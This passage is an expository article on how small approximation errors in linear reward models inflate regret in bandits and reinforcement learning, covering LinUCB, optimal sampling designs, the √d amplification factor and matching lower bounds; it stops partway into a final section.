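# How small errors in a linear model become large losses in bandits and reinforcement learning

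## Bandits, linear models, approximation error and optimism

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one action from a set in each of n rounds and receives a random reward whose mean depends on the action. The learner does not see the rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to play them to learn which one pays best, and so spends some coins on bad machines. The same problem arises whenever earlier decisions determine the data available for later ones. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of news articles for a module on Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem. The actions were the articles, and the reward was 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 otherwise.

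Regret measures how well the learner did. It is the total reward that the learner gave up over n rounds, compared with always taking the best action. If μ(a) is the mean reward of action a, μ* is the largest of these means and Aₜ is the action in round t, then

regret = n·μ* − E[μ(A₁) + … + μ(Aₙ)].

If the best article has a click rate of 5% and the learner shows a 4% article a thousand times, the regret from those rounds is 10 clicks. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner has to try things, but if it grows more slowly than n, the loss per round shrinks towards zero. A wrong model tends to make regret grow in proportion to n, so the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round.

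### The linear model and its error

A learner who knows nothing about how the actions relate to each other has to try all of them. With N actions the best achievable regret is then of order √(Nn), up to logarithmic factors, as Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, recall. That is a poor prospect for a site with 100,000 articles. The usual remedy is to describe each action by features: a list of d known numbers, such as the topic of an article, its age and its length. The linear reward model then assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of the features,

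μ(a) = ⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d,

where a stands for the feature list of the action and θ is a list of d unknown coefficients. The number d is the dimension. Each click on one article now carries information about every other article, and the learner has d quantities to estimate instead of N. The best-known algorithms for this model have regret of order d√n. With 100 features and 100,000 articles that means 100√n in place of about 316√n, and the advantage widens as the catalogue grows.

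Real rewards are seldom exactly linear. Ghosh and colleagues give two ordinary reasons. People design features from knowledge of the domain, without asking whether rewards are linear in them, and the measurements behind the features contain noise, which is enough to push the true rewards off any linear formula. The size of the departure is the approximation error, ε. Following Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, ε is the largest gap, over all actions, between the true mean reward and the best linear prediction of it:

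ε = min over θ of max over a of |μ(a) − ⟨a, θ⟩|.

Suppose two actions each have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and their mean rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. A linear model would be exact only if the second reward were double the first. The maximum error is smallest at θ = 0.4, which predicts 0.4 and 0.8. Both predictions are off by 0.1, so ε = 0.1. Raising θ makes the second prediction worse, and lowering it makes the first worse.

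A linear class with ε above zero is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true reward function. Collecting more data does not reduce ε, because ε depends only on the features and the true rewards. Since ε is a maximum over actions, one action in a million that the class fits badly is enough to make it large, even if that action is never worth taking.

### Least squares, confidence sets and LinUCB

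Suppose for the moment that the model is exact, so that the learner observes Yₜ = ⟨Xₜ, θ⟩ + noise after playing an action with features Xₜ. Least squares estimates θ by the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed rewards. With a small penalty λ on large coefficients, which keeps the problem solvable before the data cover every direction, the estimate after t rounds is

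θ̂ = G⁻¹(X₁Y₁ + … + XₜYₜ), with G = λI + X₁X₁ᵀ + … + XₜXₜᵀ.

The matrix G summarizes the actions the learner has played, and w(a) = √(aᵀG⁻¹a) measures the uncertainty of the prediction at any action a. If each action has its own feature and no others, w(a) is 1/√(λ + number of times the learner has played a), which matches the familiar rule that errors shrink as one over the square root of the sample size. In general, w(a) is small whenever the learner has often played actions that resemble a, even if it has never played a itself.

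A confidence set collects all the values of θ that remain plausible given the data. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, and in all rounds at once, the true θ satisfies

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀG(θ̂ − θ) ≤ β², with β = R√(d·log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ,

where R is the scale of the noise, L bounds the length of the feature vectors and S bounds the length of θ. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, thin in the directions that the learner has explored well and long in the others, and its radius β grows roughly like √(d·log t). The hard part of the proof is that the learner's choices depend on its earlier observations, so the textbook intervals for a fixed set of experiments do not apply. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list Li and colleagues among several authors who had missed this point. Their own proof handles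 it with a bound for martingales, which are random sums whose next step has mean zero given everything that came before.

What should a learner do with such a set? Optimism is the principle of choosing the action with the highest plausible value given the data. Here that means searching over all actions, and over all θ in the ellipsoid, for the largest predicted reward. The search over θ has a closed form. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no point of the ellipsoid can change the prediction for action a by more than β·w(a), and one point on its boundary changes it upwards by exactly that much. So the optimistic learner plays the action that maximises

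⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β·w(a).

The LinUCB rule (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) scores each action by its least-squares estimate plus a bonus, βw, that allows for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose β = 5. An action with estimate 0.50 and w = 0.01 scores 0.55, while one with estimate 0.40 and w = 0.05 scores 0.65, so LinUCB tries the second. Its w falls with each play, so if the action is as poor as its estimate, the algorithm soon stops choosing it.

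Li and colleagues introduced LinUCB with a separate coefficient vector for each article. On a Yahoo dataset of over 33 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features. The theory is mostly about the version above, which uses one θ for all actions.

When the model is exact and θ lies in the ellipsoid, the score of the best action is at least μ*, and LinUCB plays an action whose score is at least as high. That score exceeds the chosen action's true mean by at most 2β·w(Xₜ), so the regret of the round is also at most this amount. Playing an action shrinks w in its direction, and a calculation with the determinant of G shows that the squares w(Xₜ)² add up to about d·log n over n rounds. The sum of the w(Xₜ) is therefore at most about √(n·d·log n). Multiplying by β, which is about √(d·log n), gives a regret of order d√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

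Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved this bound in 2011, and for some action sets no algorithm can improve on its order. For example, if the actions are all the vectors with entries between −1 and 1, every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times d√n for some θ. Regret can be smaller when each round offers only a modest number K of actions. For this case, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) gives an upper bound of order √(dn), up to factors logarithmic in K and n, and a matching lower bound.

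The argument requires θ to be in the ellipsoid, but β accounts only for random noise, not for error in the linear model.

### Changing actions, and decisions with consequences

In a contextual bandit, the available actions and their features change from round to round, and regret compares the learner with the best action available in each round. Li and colleagues give the example of a news site where a teenage reader is more likely to click on a story about iPods than on one about retirement plans. Their features describe the reader and the article together, so the same article has different features for different readers. LinUCB works here without modification because it scores whatever actions are available. Methods that test a fixed set of actions on a planned schedule are harder to apply, because an action they are due to test may not be available again.

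Reinforcement learning extends bandits by letting the learner's actions affect the choices it faces next. The learner is in a state, and its action brings a reward and a random move to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. For a robot in a building, the state is its position, the actions are directions, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the charger. A policy assigns an action to every state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, after which the learner starts again. Some papers drop the episodes and instead multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. The horizon is then replaced by 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

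The Q-function gives the expected total future reward after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. If turning left at a junction leads to the charger in three more steps, its Q-value is 1 under a policy that continues to the charger and 0 under a policy that turns back. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and a single step, so its Q-function is the mean reward μ. The definition of approximation error therefore extends to MDPs by taking the maximum over all state-action pairs. Lattimore and colleagues assume that the features approximate the Q-function of every policy to within ε, which is a much stronger assumption than requiring this only for the best policy.

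Learners also differ in how they can collect data. With simulator access, which the papers call a generative model, a learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. A chess program can set up any position and try any move, but a robot learning online in a real building has to reach a room before it can find out what happens there. Lattimore's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning Theory*, also describe an intermediate case, in which the learner can return to any state it has already seen but cannot jump to a new one.

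A linear MDP is a decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. Each pair of state s and action a has a feature vector φ(s, a) of length d. The mean reward is ⟨φ(s, a), v⟩ for a fixed vector v, and the probability of moving to state s′ is ⟨φ(s, a), m(s′)⟩ for a vector m(s′) that depends only on s′. Any process with finitely many states and actions is a linear MDP if each pair gets its own feature, but d then equals the number of pairs, so the assumption is useful only when a much smaller d is enough. The assumption is strong because it makes the Q-function of every policy linear in φ(s, a). The Q-function is the mean immediate reward plus an average of later value over next states, and both terms are linear in φ(s, a). The converse fails, since the Q-function of every policy can be linear in the features even when the transitions are nonlinear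 and very complicated.

### Average error and maximum error

Suppose the learner knew the best coefficients θ, so that every prediction was within ε of the truth. If it picked the action with the highest prediction, it would lose at most 2ε per decision, by overrating its own choice by ε and underrating the best action by ε. So one might hope for regret of about εn over n rounds, which is already large over a long run. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret from learning, d√n, and the regret from model error, εn, both reach 10,000 after a million rounds. After that, the model error dominates.

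The learner, however, has to estimate θ from rewards that contain the model error. In supervised learning, where a program learns to predict from labelled examples, this usually does little harm. Suppose the learner draws n actions at random from some distribution, fits least squares to their rewards, and tests the fit on a new action from the same distribution. Lattimore and colleagues note that, under mild conditions on the features, the expected squared error is of order d/n + ε². The first term vanishes as n grows, leaving a typical error of about ε, with no factor of d.

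The guarantee covers only the average error over the distribution that supplied the data, but a learner that must pick the best action is exposed to the maximum error. Suppose 999 of 1,000 actions have a reward of 0.5 and correct estimates, while the last has a reward of 0 and an estimate of 1. The average squared error over all the actions is only 0.001, but a learner who picks the highest estimate chooses the last action and loses 0.5. Picking the highest estimate favors actions whose estimates are too high. Underestimates also do damage, because a learner who underrates the best action may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Refitting does not solve the problem, because all the actions share the same d coefficients, and a better fit at one can worsen the fit at others. Ghosh and colleagues observed that statisticians had long studied wrong models in regression, but had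 judged them by overall distortion rather than by the reward of the highest-ranked action.

The amplification factor is the loss per decision that remains with unlimited data, divided by ε. A learner who knew the best coefficients would have a factor of at most 2. Least squares on well-chosen actions has a factor of order √d, where d is the number of features, so with 100 features an error of 0.01 can become a loss of about 0.1 per decision. For some feature sets, no algorithm does better without trying a vast number of actions. LinUCB with its usual bonus can do much worse. In a contextual bandit with enough rounds, its loss per decision can stay large however small ε is. In reinforcement learning with a long horizon, a learner whose features fit the values almost perfectly may still need exponentially many trials to find a good policy.

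## How least squares multiplies the approximation error by the square root of the dimension

In a least-squares fit, model error at the sampled actions affects the coefficients and, through them, every prediction. To isolate this effect, suppose that rewards contain no noise, so one play of an action reveals its mean reward exactly. Lattimore and colleagues analysed this version of the problem in 2019. The learner queries some actions, fits a linear model to the observed rewards and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Any loss therefore comes from the features.

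### From errors in the data to errors in the predictions

Let θ be the best coefficients, the ones whose largest error over all actions is ε. Every mean reward then splits into a linear part and a deviation:

μ(a) = ⟨a, θ⟩ + Δ(a), with |Δ(a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

The learner picks a sampling design ρ, which gives each action a weight ρ(a). The weights add up to 1, and most of them are zero. The learner queries the actions with positive weight and fits least squares to the answers, weighting each squared difference by ρ(a). The solution is

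θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ ρ(a)μ(a)a, with M = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ,

where the sums run over all actions. The matrix M is the matrix G of LinUCB per unit of data: if the learner plays t rounds in these proportions, G is t times M, apart from the penalty term.

Now put the split form of μ into the solution. The linear part contributes M⁻¹Mθ, which is just θ, so what remains is

θ̂ − θ = M⁻¹ Σ ρ(a)Δ(a)a.

If the sampled deviations are all zero, the fit is perfect. Otherwise the prediction at any action b, sampled or not, moves by

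⟨b, θ̂ − θ⟩ = Σ ρ(a)Δ(a)⟨b, M⁻¹a⟩.

The number ⟨b, M⁻¹a⟩ measures how strongly an answer at a pushes the prediction at b. Each deviation is at most ε in size, and in the worst case its sign always agrees with the sign of the push, so that nothing cancels. The error at b is therefore at most

ε · Σ ρ(a)|⟨b, M⁻¹a⟩|.

This sum is a weighted average of absolute values, and such an average never exceeds the root of the average square. The average square is bᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹b, which simplifies to bᵀM⁻¹b. So

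|⟨b, θ̂ − θ⟩| ≤ ε√(bᵀM⁻¹b).

The quantity bᵀM⁻¹b is the leverage of b under the design. It is large when b points in a direction that the sampled actions barely cover. If g is the largest leverage over all actions, every prediction is within ε√g of the best linear prediction and within ε(1 + √g) of the true mean reward.

The last inequality can be loose, because an average of absolute values can be well below the root mean square. The sum it replaces, maximised over b, is the Lebesgue constant of the fit, and for some features it is far below √g. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) treats √d as the worst-case order for predictions at individual actions, but shows that additional structure in the features can make the growth logarithmic.

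A bad design can make g very large even with two features. Suppose the learner samples the actions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) equally often, and the first answer is ε too low and the second ε too high. The fit attributes the 2ε difference to the second feature, which changed by only 0.1, so the second coefficient and the prediction at (0, 1) are both 20ε too high. This matches the formula, since the leverage of (0, 1) under this design is 400, and its square root is 20. If the learner samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the largest leverage among the three actions falls to 2.02, and the factor to about 1.4. The online lecture notes RL Theory make the same point for reinforcement learning, where a learner measures a policy's value at a few state-action pairs and extrapolates to the rest. Unless it chooses those pairs carefully, the error elsewhere can be arbitrarily large.

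### The best achievable leverage

However the learner distributes its weight, the average leverage of the sampled actions is exactly d, because

Σ ρ(a)aᵀM⁻¹a = trace(M⁻¹M) = d.

The largest leverage cannot be below the average, so g is at least d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design reaches this floor. Their theorem, for feature vectors that span all d dimensions, makes three properties of a design equivalent:

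- it minimises g, the worst-case leverage;
- it maximises the determinant of M;
- its worst-case leverage is exactly d.

A design with these properties is an optimal design, and there is always one that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 actions.

The link with the determinant also explains why the theorem is true. Moving a small share of a design's weight onto one action a changes the logarithm of the determinant of M at the rate aᵀM⁻¹a − d. If any action had leverage above d, moving weight towards it would increase the determinant. This is impossible at the design with the largest determinant, so no action has leverage above d there. *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2024) gives the full argument.

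The actions in an optimal design lie on the surface of the smallest-volume ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains every feature vector. The learner therefore samples extreme actions spread over all directions. The design depends on the features and not on the rewards, so the learner can compute it before its first query.

When g = d, least squares multiplies the approximation error by √d. This factor comes from the worst-case signs of the errors and from a limit on how evenly any design can cover d dimensions.

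### How many queries it takes

An optimal design may need d(d + 1)/2 actions, or 5,050 when d is 100. Lattimore and colleagues use a design with fewer actions, based on a result from Michael Todd's 2016 book on minimum-volume ellipsoids. The result guarantees a design with g ≤ 2d and at most 4d·log log d + 16 actions, or about 630 when d is 100. This limit doesn't depend on the number of articles in the catalogue.

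Every prediction is now within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true mean reward. The learner names the action with the highest prediction. Its loss can be at most twice the prediction error, so the action it names is within

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01 the guaranteed loss is about 0.30. That is a weak promise if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and once ε exceeds about 0.033 the guarantee is empty. With ε = 0.001 the guaranteed loss is 0.03, which many applications could live with. Features are useful, in other words, when ε is small compared with 1/√d.

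The query count leaves out the computation needed to find the design. The standard method goes through the features of every action and takes on the order of kd²·log log d arithmetic operations for k actions. For 100,000 articles and 100 features, this is a few billion operations, which is trivial for a computer. The method is infeasible if the actions are, say, all the possible delivery routes through a city. Lattimore and colleagues list the need to examine every feature vector first among their open questions.

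Krieg and colleagues have since reduced the number of queries to 2d. They started from a theorem of Kadets and Snobar in functional analysis, which guarantees a linear rule for approximating a function with an error at most 1 + √d times the smallest possible. In a bandit, the function is the list of all mean rewards. The theorem does not specify what information about the function the rule requires. They showed that 2d well-chosen values of the function are enough, and that plain least squares, with equal weight on each value, has an error of at most C√d·ε. Their proof thins the Kiefer–Wolfowitz design to 2d points.

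They also showed that √d is the right order for any number of samples proportional to d, but with exactly d samples the factor has to grow in proportion to d for some feature sets. Their proof gives a constant of C = 60, so with d = 100 and ε = 0.01 their bound on the prediction error is 6. This is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, whereas the design with 630 actions guarantees 0.15. The 2024 result therefore settles how the number of queries has to grow with d, but the older guarantee is still better for a learner with 100 features.

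### An example that reaches the bound

Suppose the learner samples the d coordinate directions, (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, with equal weight. If no feature vector is longer than 1, this is an optimal design, because M is the identity matrix divided by d and the leverage of an action is therefore d times its squared length, which is at most d. Now suppose each of the d observed values is ε above the best linear prediction. Least squares fits these values exactly, so every coefficient is ε too high.

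Now predict the reward of the diagonal action (1, …, 1)/√d. Each of the d coefficients adds an error of ε/√d, and the total is

d · ε/√d = ε√d.

With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the least-squares prediction is 0.1 higher than the best linear prediction, which is ten times the error at any sampled action. If the true reward of the diagonal action is ε below the best linear prediction, the least-squares prediction exceeds the true reward by 0.11, which is exactly ε(1 + √g). In that case no other coefficients fit these 101 actions better than θ does, so ε is the approximation error and not an overestimate of it.

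This prediction error can cause a loss of about the same size. Let θ be 0.099 on the first feature and zero on the others. The first coordinate action then has a true reward of 0.109, which the learner has measured correctly. The diagonal action has a true reward of about zero, but its predicted reward is 0.1099. Because this is slightly higher, the learner chooses the diagonal action and loses about 0.109.

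An error of ε√d can occur even when the hundred deviations don't all have the same sign. If their signs were random, most of the deviations would cancel at the diagonal action, and the error there would typically be about ε. But suppose the action set also contains all 2ᵈ vectors with entries +1/√d or −1/√d. Whatever the signs of the deviations, the entries of one of these vectors have the same signs, so its prediction is too high by ε√d. The learner ranks all the actions by their predictions, so it tends to choose this one.

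In the small example, one more query before committing would show the learner that the diagonal action is overrated. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the learner may have to check a great many overrated actions before it finds a good one. For some feature sets, every algorithm that guarantees a loss close to ε needs a number of queries exponential in d.

### Noise averages out and the model error stays

Real rewards are noisy, and the derivation covers this with a small change. If each answer carries an extra error of at most β, the deviation at a sampled action is at most ε + β, and every prediction is within

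ε + (ε + β)√(2d)

of the truth. A learner who plays each action in the design many times can make β as small as it likes. The term ε√(2d) does not move, because repeating an action returns the same deviation every time.

Lattimore and colleagues show that if the learner spreads about m plays according to the design, random noise shifts a given prediction by at most √((4d/m)·log(1/α)) with probability at least 1 − 2α, and the deviations shift it by at most 2ε√d. The constant is slightly larger than before because the learner must round its plays to whole numbers. With d = 100, ε = 0.01, noise of scale 1 and a probability of 99%, the bounds on the noise term and the model error are both 0.2 after 53,000 plays. After 5.3 million plays, the bound on the noise term is 0.02, but the bound on the model error is still 0.2. Beyond the first hundred thousand plays or so, the learner would gain more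 from better features than from more data.

### When the learner cannot choose its data

All of this assumes that the learner can freely choose which actions to sample. In a contextual bandit, it can only choose among the actions available in each round, and these may leave some directions almost uncovered for a long time. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) worked out how much loss model error can cause in this setting. Their paper is about reinforcement learning, of which contextual bandits are the single-step case.

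After t rounds the learner has played actions with features X₁, …, Xₜ, and the deviations shift its prediction at b by bᵀG⁻¹(X₁Δ₁ + … + XₜΔₜ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this shift by w(b), the uncertainty measure in the LinUCB bonus, times the size of the sum in brackets, measured through G⁻¹. The projection bound of Zanette and colleagues limits that size:

(ΣXₛΔₛ)ᵀG⁻¹(ΣXₛΔₛ) ≤ tε².

To prove the bound, let A be the matrix whose rows are the features, and let D be the vector of the t deviations. The left side is then DᵀA(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀD. If the penalty λ is zero, the matrix in the middle projects D onto the vectors that a linear function of the features could produce. A projection never makes a vector longer, and a positive λ only shrinks the result further, so the left side is at most the squared length of D. That is at most tε², since each of the t entries is at most ε in absolute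 value. The proof does not depend on how the learner or its environment picked the actions, so the bound holds for every sequence of actions.

The model error therefore shifts the prediction at b by at most ε√t·w(b). If the t plays follow an optimal design, w(b) is at most √(d/t) and the bound is again ε√d. Otherwise, w(b) can stay close to 1 for an action in a direction the plays rarely covered, and the bound then grows like ε√t.

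This can happen with a single feature. Let ε be 0.01 and the true coefficient be zero, and suppose that for 10,000 rounds the only available action has feature value 0.01 and mean reward 0.01. The reward comes entirely from the deviation from the linear model, but the data look as they would if the coefficient were 1. With λ = 1, the penalty halves the estimate to 0.5, so the learner predicts 0.5 for a new action with feature value 1, whose true reward is zero. The error is 50 times ε, even though d is 1. With four times as many rounds and a feature value half as large, it would be 100 times ε.

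But the learner finds out quickly if it plays the new action. One play lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 0.33, and after eight plays it is 0.1. In general, a large error requires a large w, and the sum of squares that limits LinUCB's regret also limits how often w can be large. If λ = 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1, that sum is at most 2d·log(1 + n/d) over n rounds. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, the shifts ε√t·w(Xₜ) add up to at most

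εn√(2d·log(1 + n/d)).

Per round, this bound is again ε√d, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, that factor raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.43 per round. Still, the bound depends on d in the same way as it would for a learner that could choose its data freely. Zanette and colleagues credit the projection bound with improving on the best earlier analysis of approximately linear MDPs by a factor of √d.

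The average covers only the actions the learner plays, so it doesn't prevent the learner from overlooking a good action that the model error has made look poor.

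## Why no algorithm can always avoid the square-root factor

Least squares on an optimal design loses at most about ε√d. For some feature sets, no algorithm can keep the loss close to ε unless it tries a huge number of actions. The proof uses a problem with one good action hidden among many, and features that fit the rewards closely whichever action is the good one. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) made this argument for reinforcement learning in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, placing the reward at the end of one path through a branching tree of states. Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to bandits in the same year.

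### One paying action among many

Suppose that one of k actions gives a reward of 1, all the others give 0, and rewards contain no noise. The learner knows this but doesn't know which action gives the 1. A reward of 0 rules out only the action just tried. If the rewarding action is equally likely to be any of the k, a learner who tries them in any order, without repeats, finds it after (k + 1)/2 queries on average. Choosing the order at random does not help, because every order has the same average. With a million actions, the search takes about half a million queries on average.

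Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and the vectors are chosen so that the inner product ⟨a, b⟩ of any two different ones lies between −η and η, for some small η. Suppose action a* has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. With coefficients θ = a*, the linear model correctly predicts ⟨a*, a*⟩ = 1 for a* and predicts a value between −η and η for every other action. Its error is therefore never more than η.

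The same holds whichever action gives the reward, with that action's feature vector as the coefficients. The learner knows the features and knows that some linear function fits to within η, but k candidates fit equally well, so it has to search as if it had no features.

### Fitting many directions into few dimensions

The construction needs k vectors in d dimensions that are all nearly perpendicular. Exactly perpendicular vectors are scarce, since d dimensions have room for only d of them, but a small tolerance makes room for exponentially many. For two random vectors of length 1, the probability that their inner product falls outside the range from −η to η is at most 2·exp(−dη²/2). Among k random vectors there are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair falls outside the range is below k²·exp(−dη²/2). With

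η = √(8 log k / d)

this is 1/k². Almost any random choice of vectors will do.

Lattimore and colleagues get the vectors from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that any k points can be mapped into a space whose dimension grows only with log k while barely changing the distances between them. Applying it to the k perpendicular coordinate directions of a k-dimensional space gives k nearly perpendicular directions in far fewer dimensions. They show that such features exist for k actions if d is at least 8 log k/ε². With these features, any algorithm that always finds an action less than 1 below the best, for every reward function within ε of linear, needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average in the worst case. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, this bound holds with 11,053 features. That is about one feature for every 90 actions, but the features still don't reduce the number of queries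 the learner needs.

### How accuracy trades against queries

If the hidden action pays δ instead of 1, the coefficients δa* fit its reward exactly and err by at most δη elsewhere. An approximation error of ε therefore allows η = ε/δ. A smaller payoff leaves room for larger inner products, and so for more actions to hide it among. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for every δ above ε there is a feature set for which guaranteeing a loss below δ takes at least

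½·exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

queries.

When d = 1,000, getting within 2ε of the best action can take 1.8 × 10¹³ queries, or about seven months at a million queries per second. Getting within 3ε can take 530,000. For 5ε the formula gives only 74, and for 10ε fewer than two. The near-optimal design of the previous section needs about 7,700 queries for any feature set, but it only guarantees a loss of at most 91ε.

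For losses between 5ε and 91ε, the formula gives a weaker bound than a simpler argument. If 1,000 actions have exactly perpendicular features, a linear function can fit any rewards, so finding a hidden payoff takes about 500 queries even with ε = 0. By the formula, some feature sets force a loss of about 3.6ε on a learner with a budget of 7,700 queries. This is far below 91ε, so the two results together determine how the loss grows with d only up to logarithmic factors, and they leave a wide gap at realistic sizes.

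The argument also gives a bound on regret, and noise does not affect it. For a suitable feature set, every algorithm faces some reward function within ε of linear for which

regret ≥ ε · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 log k)).

Here the hidden action pays ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)). Until the learner plays it, the rewards it observes have the same distribution wherever the action is, so it has nothing to go on and loses the full payoff in each round. (An exact count of these rounds gives n − n(n + 1)/(2k) for n up to k, which can fall about a quarter short of the minimum in the formula. This changes the constant and nothing else.)

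With a million actions and 1,000 features, the square root in the theorem is 3.0, whereas √1000 is about 32. The theorem's value is smaller because it divides by 8 log k, which is about 110 here, before taking the root. At ε = 0.01, the theorem implies a loss of about 0.03 per round for the first few hundred thousand rounds.

The forced loss also ends once the learner has had time to try every action. An algorithm that ignores the features has regret of order √(kn). With a million actions, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, this falls below ε√d·n after about ten million rounds. The lower bound therefore matters when there are more actions than rounds, as on a site whose articles expire before it can test them all. Trying many actions at once does not remove the loss either. In *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) derived lower bounds for learners that choose actions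 in batches, and algorithms that match these bounds over long runs up to logarithmic factors.

### Features that force the full factor

For a problem of this size, carefully chosen vectors do much better than the 3 that random vectors give. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) studies Kerdock codes, which are sets of binary strings from the theory of error correction. A Kerdock code of length N, where N is a power of 4, contains N² strings. Any two strings differ in (N − √N)/2, N/2, (N + √N)/2 or all N positions.

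Replacing each 0 by 1/√N and each 1 by −1/√N turns the strings into feature vectors of length 1. Two vectors whose strings differ in D positions have inner product 1 − 2D/N, which can be 1/√N, 0, −1/√N or −1. Keeping one vector from each opposite pair leaves N²/2 vectors, and any two of them have an inner product of at most 1/√N in absolute value. For N = 1,024, that gives 524,288 actions with inner products of at most 1/32. The random construction needs a tolerance ten times as large for the same number of actions and features.

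Suppose the hidden action a* has reward 33ε and every other action has reward 0. A linear model with coefficients 32ε·a* predicts 32ε for the hidden action and between −ε and ε for the others, so every prediction is within ε of the true reward. An algorithm that guarantees a loss below 33ε must find the hidden action, which takes about 262,000 queries on average.

Least squares does nearly as well here with far fewer queries. The 524,288 vectors split into 512 groups of 1,024 perpendicular vectors, and each group is an optimal design. Querying one group guarantees a loss of at most 2ε(1 + √1024) = 66ε. This is within a factor of two of the best guarantee possible for any algorithm that makes fewer than about a quarter of a million queries. The √d factor can therefore arise at ordinary problem sizes, though this feature set is special.

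### The eluder dimension and uninformative features

The lower bound appeared to contradict earlier theory, in which a sufficiently accurate linear model made learning easy. Van Roy and Dong (2019) set out to reconcile the two in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*.

The earlier theory uses the eluder dimension of a function class. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as how often, in the worst case, a learner that predicts well on all its past decisions can still predict poorly on a new one. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formal definition. At a scale c, a new action is dependent on the earlier ones if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most c² also differ by at most c on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of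 the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some c no smaller than a chosen accuracy.

For linear functions of d features, this number is of order d, up to a logarithm. For the k functions in which a single action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, it is k − 1, because however many zeros the learner has seen, the next action may still be the one with reward 1. The search can take longer than it would for linear rewards because the true rewards come from a class in which nearly every action can return an unexpected reward.

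Van Roy and Dong used the linear count to design an algorithm for noiseless rewards. After t trials, the learner keeps every coefficient vector of length at most 1 whose squared errors on the data add up to at most ε²t. This set always includes the best coefficients, since they err by at most ε on each trial. The learner then tries the action for which the remaining vectors give the widest range of predictions.

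A range of 2ε√t or more counts as a surprise. Each surprise multiplies the determinant of a matrix like the LinUCB matrix G by at least 3/2. Since the features have bounded length, the determinant can grow only so far, and the surprises must stop within 3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials. All the ranges are then narrow, and the action with the highest plausible prediction is within

2ε(1 + √(3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²))))

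of the best. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that means a loss of at most 0.29 after at most 20,700 trials. An optimal design gives a better guarantee, 0.09 after 7,700 queries, but the eluder argument arrives at √d by a separate route.

The method adapts to a wrong model by widening its test. With a fixed threshold, the learner would eventually reject even the best coefficients, because their errors never average out. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) uses the same remedy in problems with many steps. Its algorithm for misspecified models differs from the one for exact models only in having a larger confidence width.

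Another way to avoid the factor would be to use a richer class that contains the true rewards, so that ε is zero. But the number of possible surprises can then become very large. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, which is a linear function with its negative values set to zero.

The upper and lower bounds can both be true because they never apply to the same problem. Van Roy and Dong compared the conditions for each bound when rewards are between 0 and 1. The lower bound requires ε√d to be at least √(8 log k), which is about 10.5 for a million actions. The upper bound guarantees a loss of at most 1/4 when ε√d is at most 0.01.

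One explanation is that the hard features contain no information about the rewards. Someone could construct them without knowing which action gives a high reward, so they cannot help a learner find that action. If a few features achieve a very small error, however, they must depend on the true rewards, which makes them useful.

They left a wide gap between 0.01 and 10.5. The constructions above narrow it considerably, since the Kerdock features are hard at ε√d ≈ 0.97, while a near-optimal design guarantees a loss of at most 1/4 whenever ε√d is below about 0.09.

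### How small an error has to be before it helps

Suppose again that one action has reward 1. Before making any queries, the learner can use the features to rule out any action for which no linear function comes within ε of the rewards that would result if that action had reward 1. Let m be the number of actions that remain.

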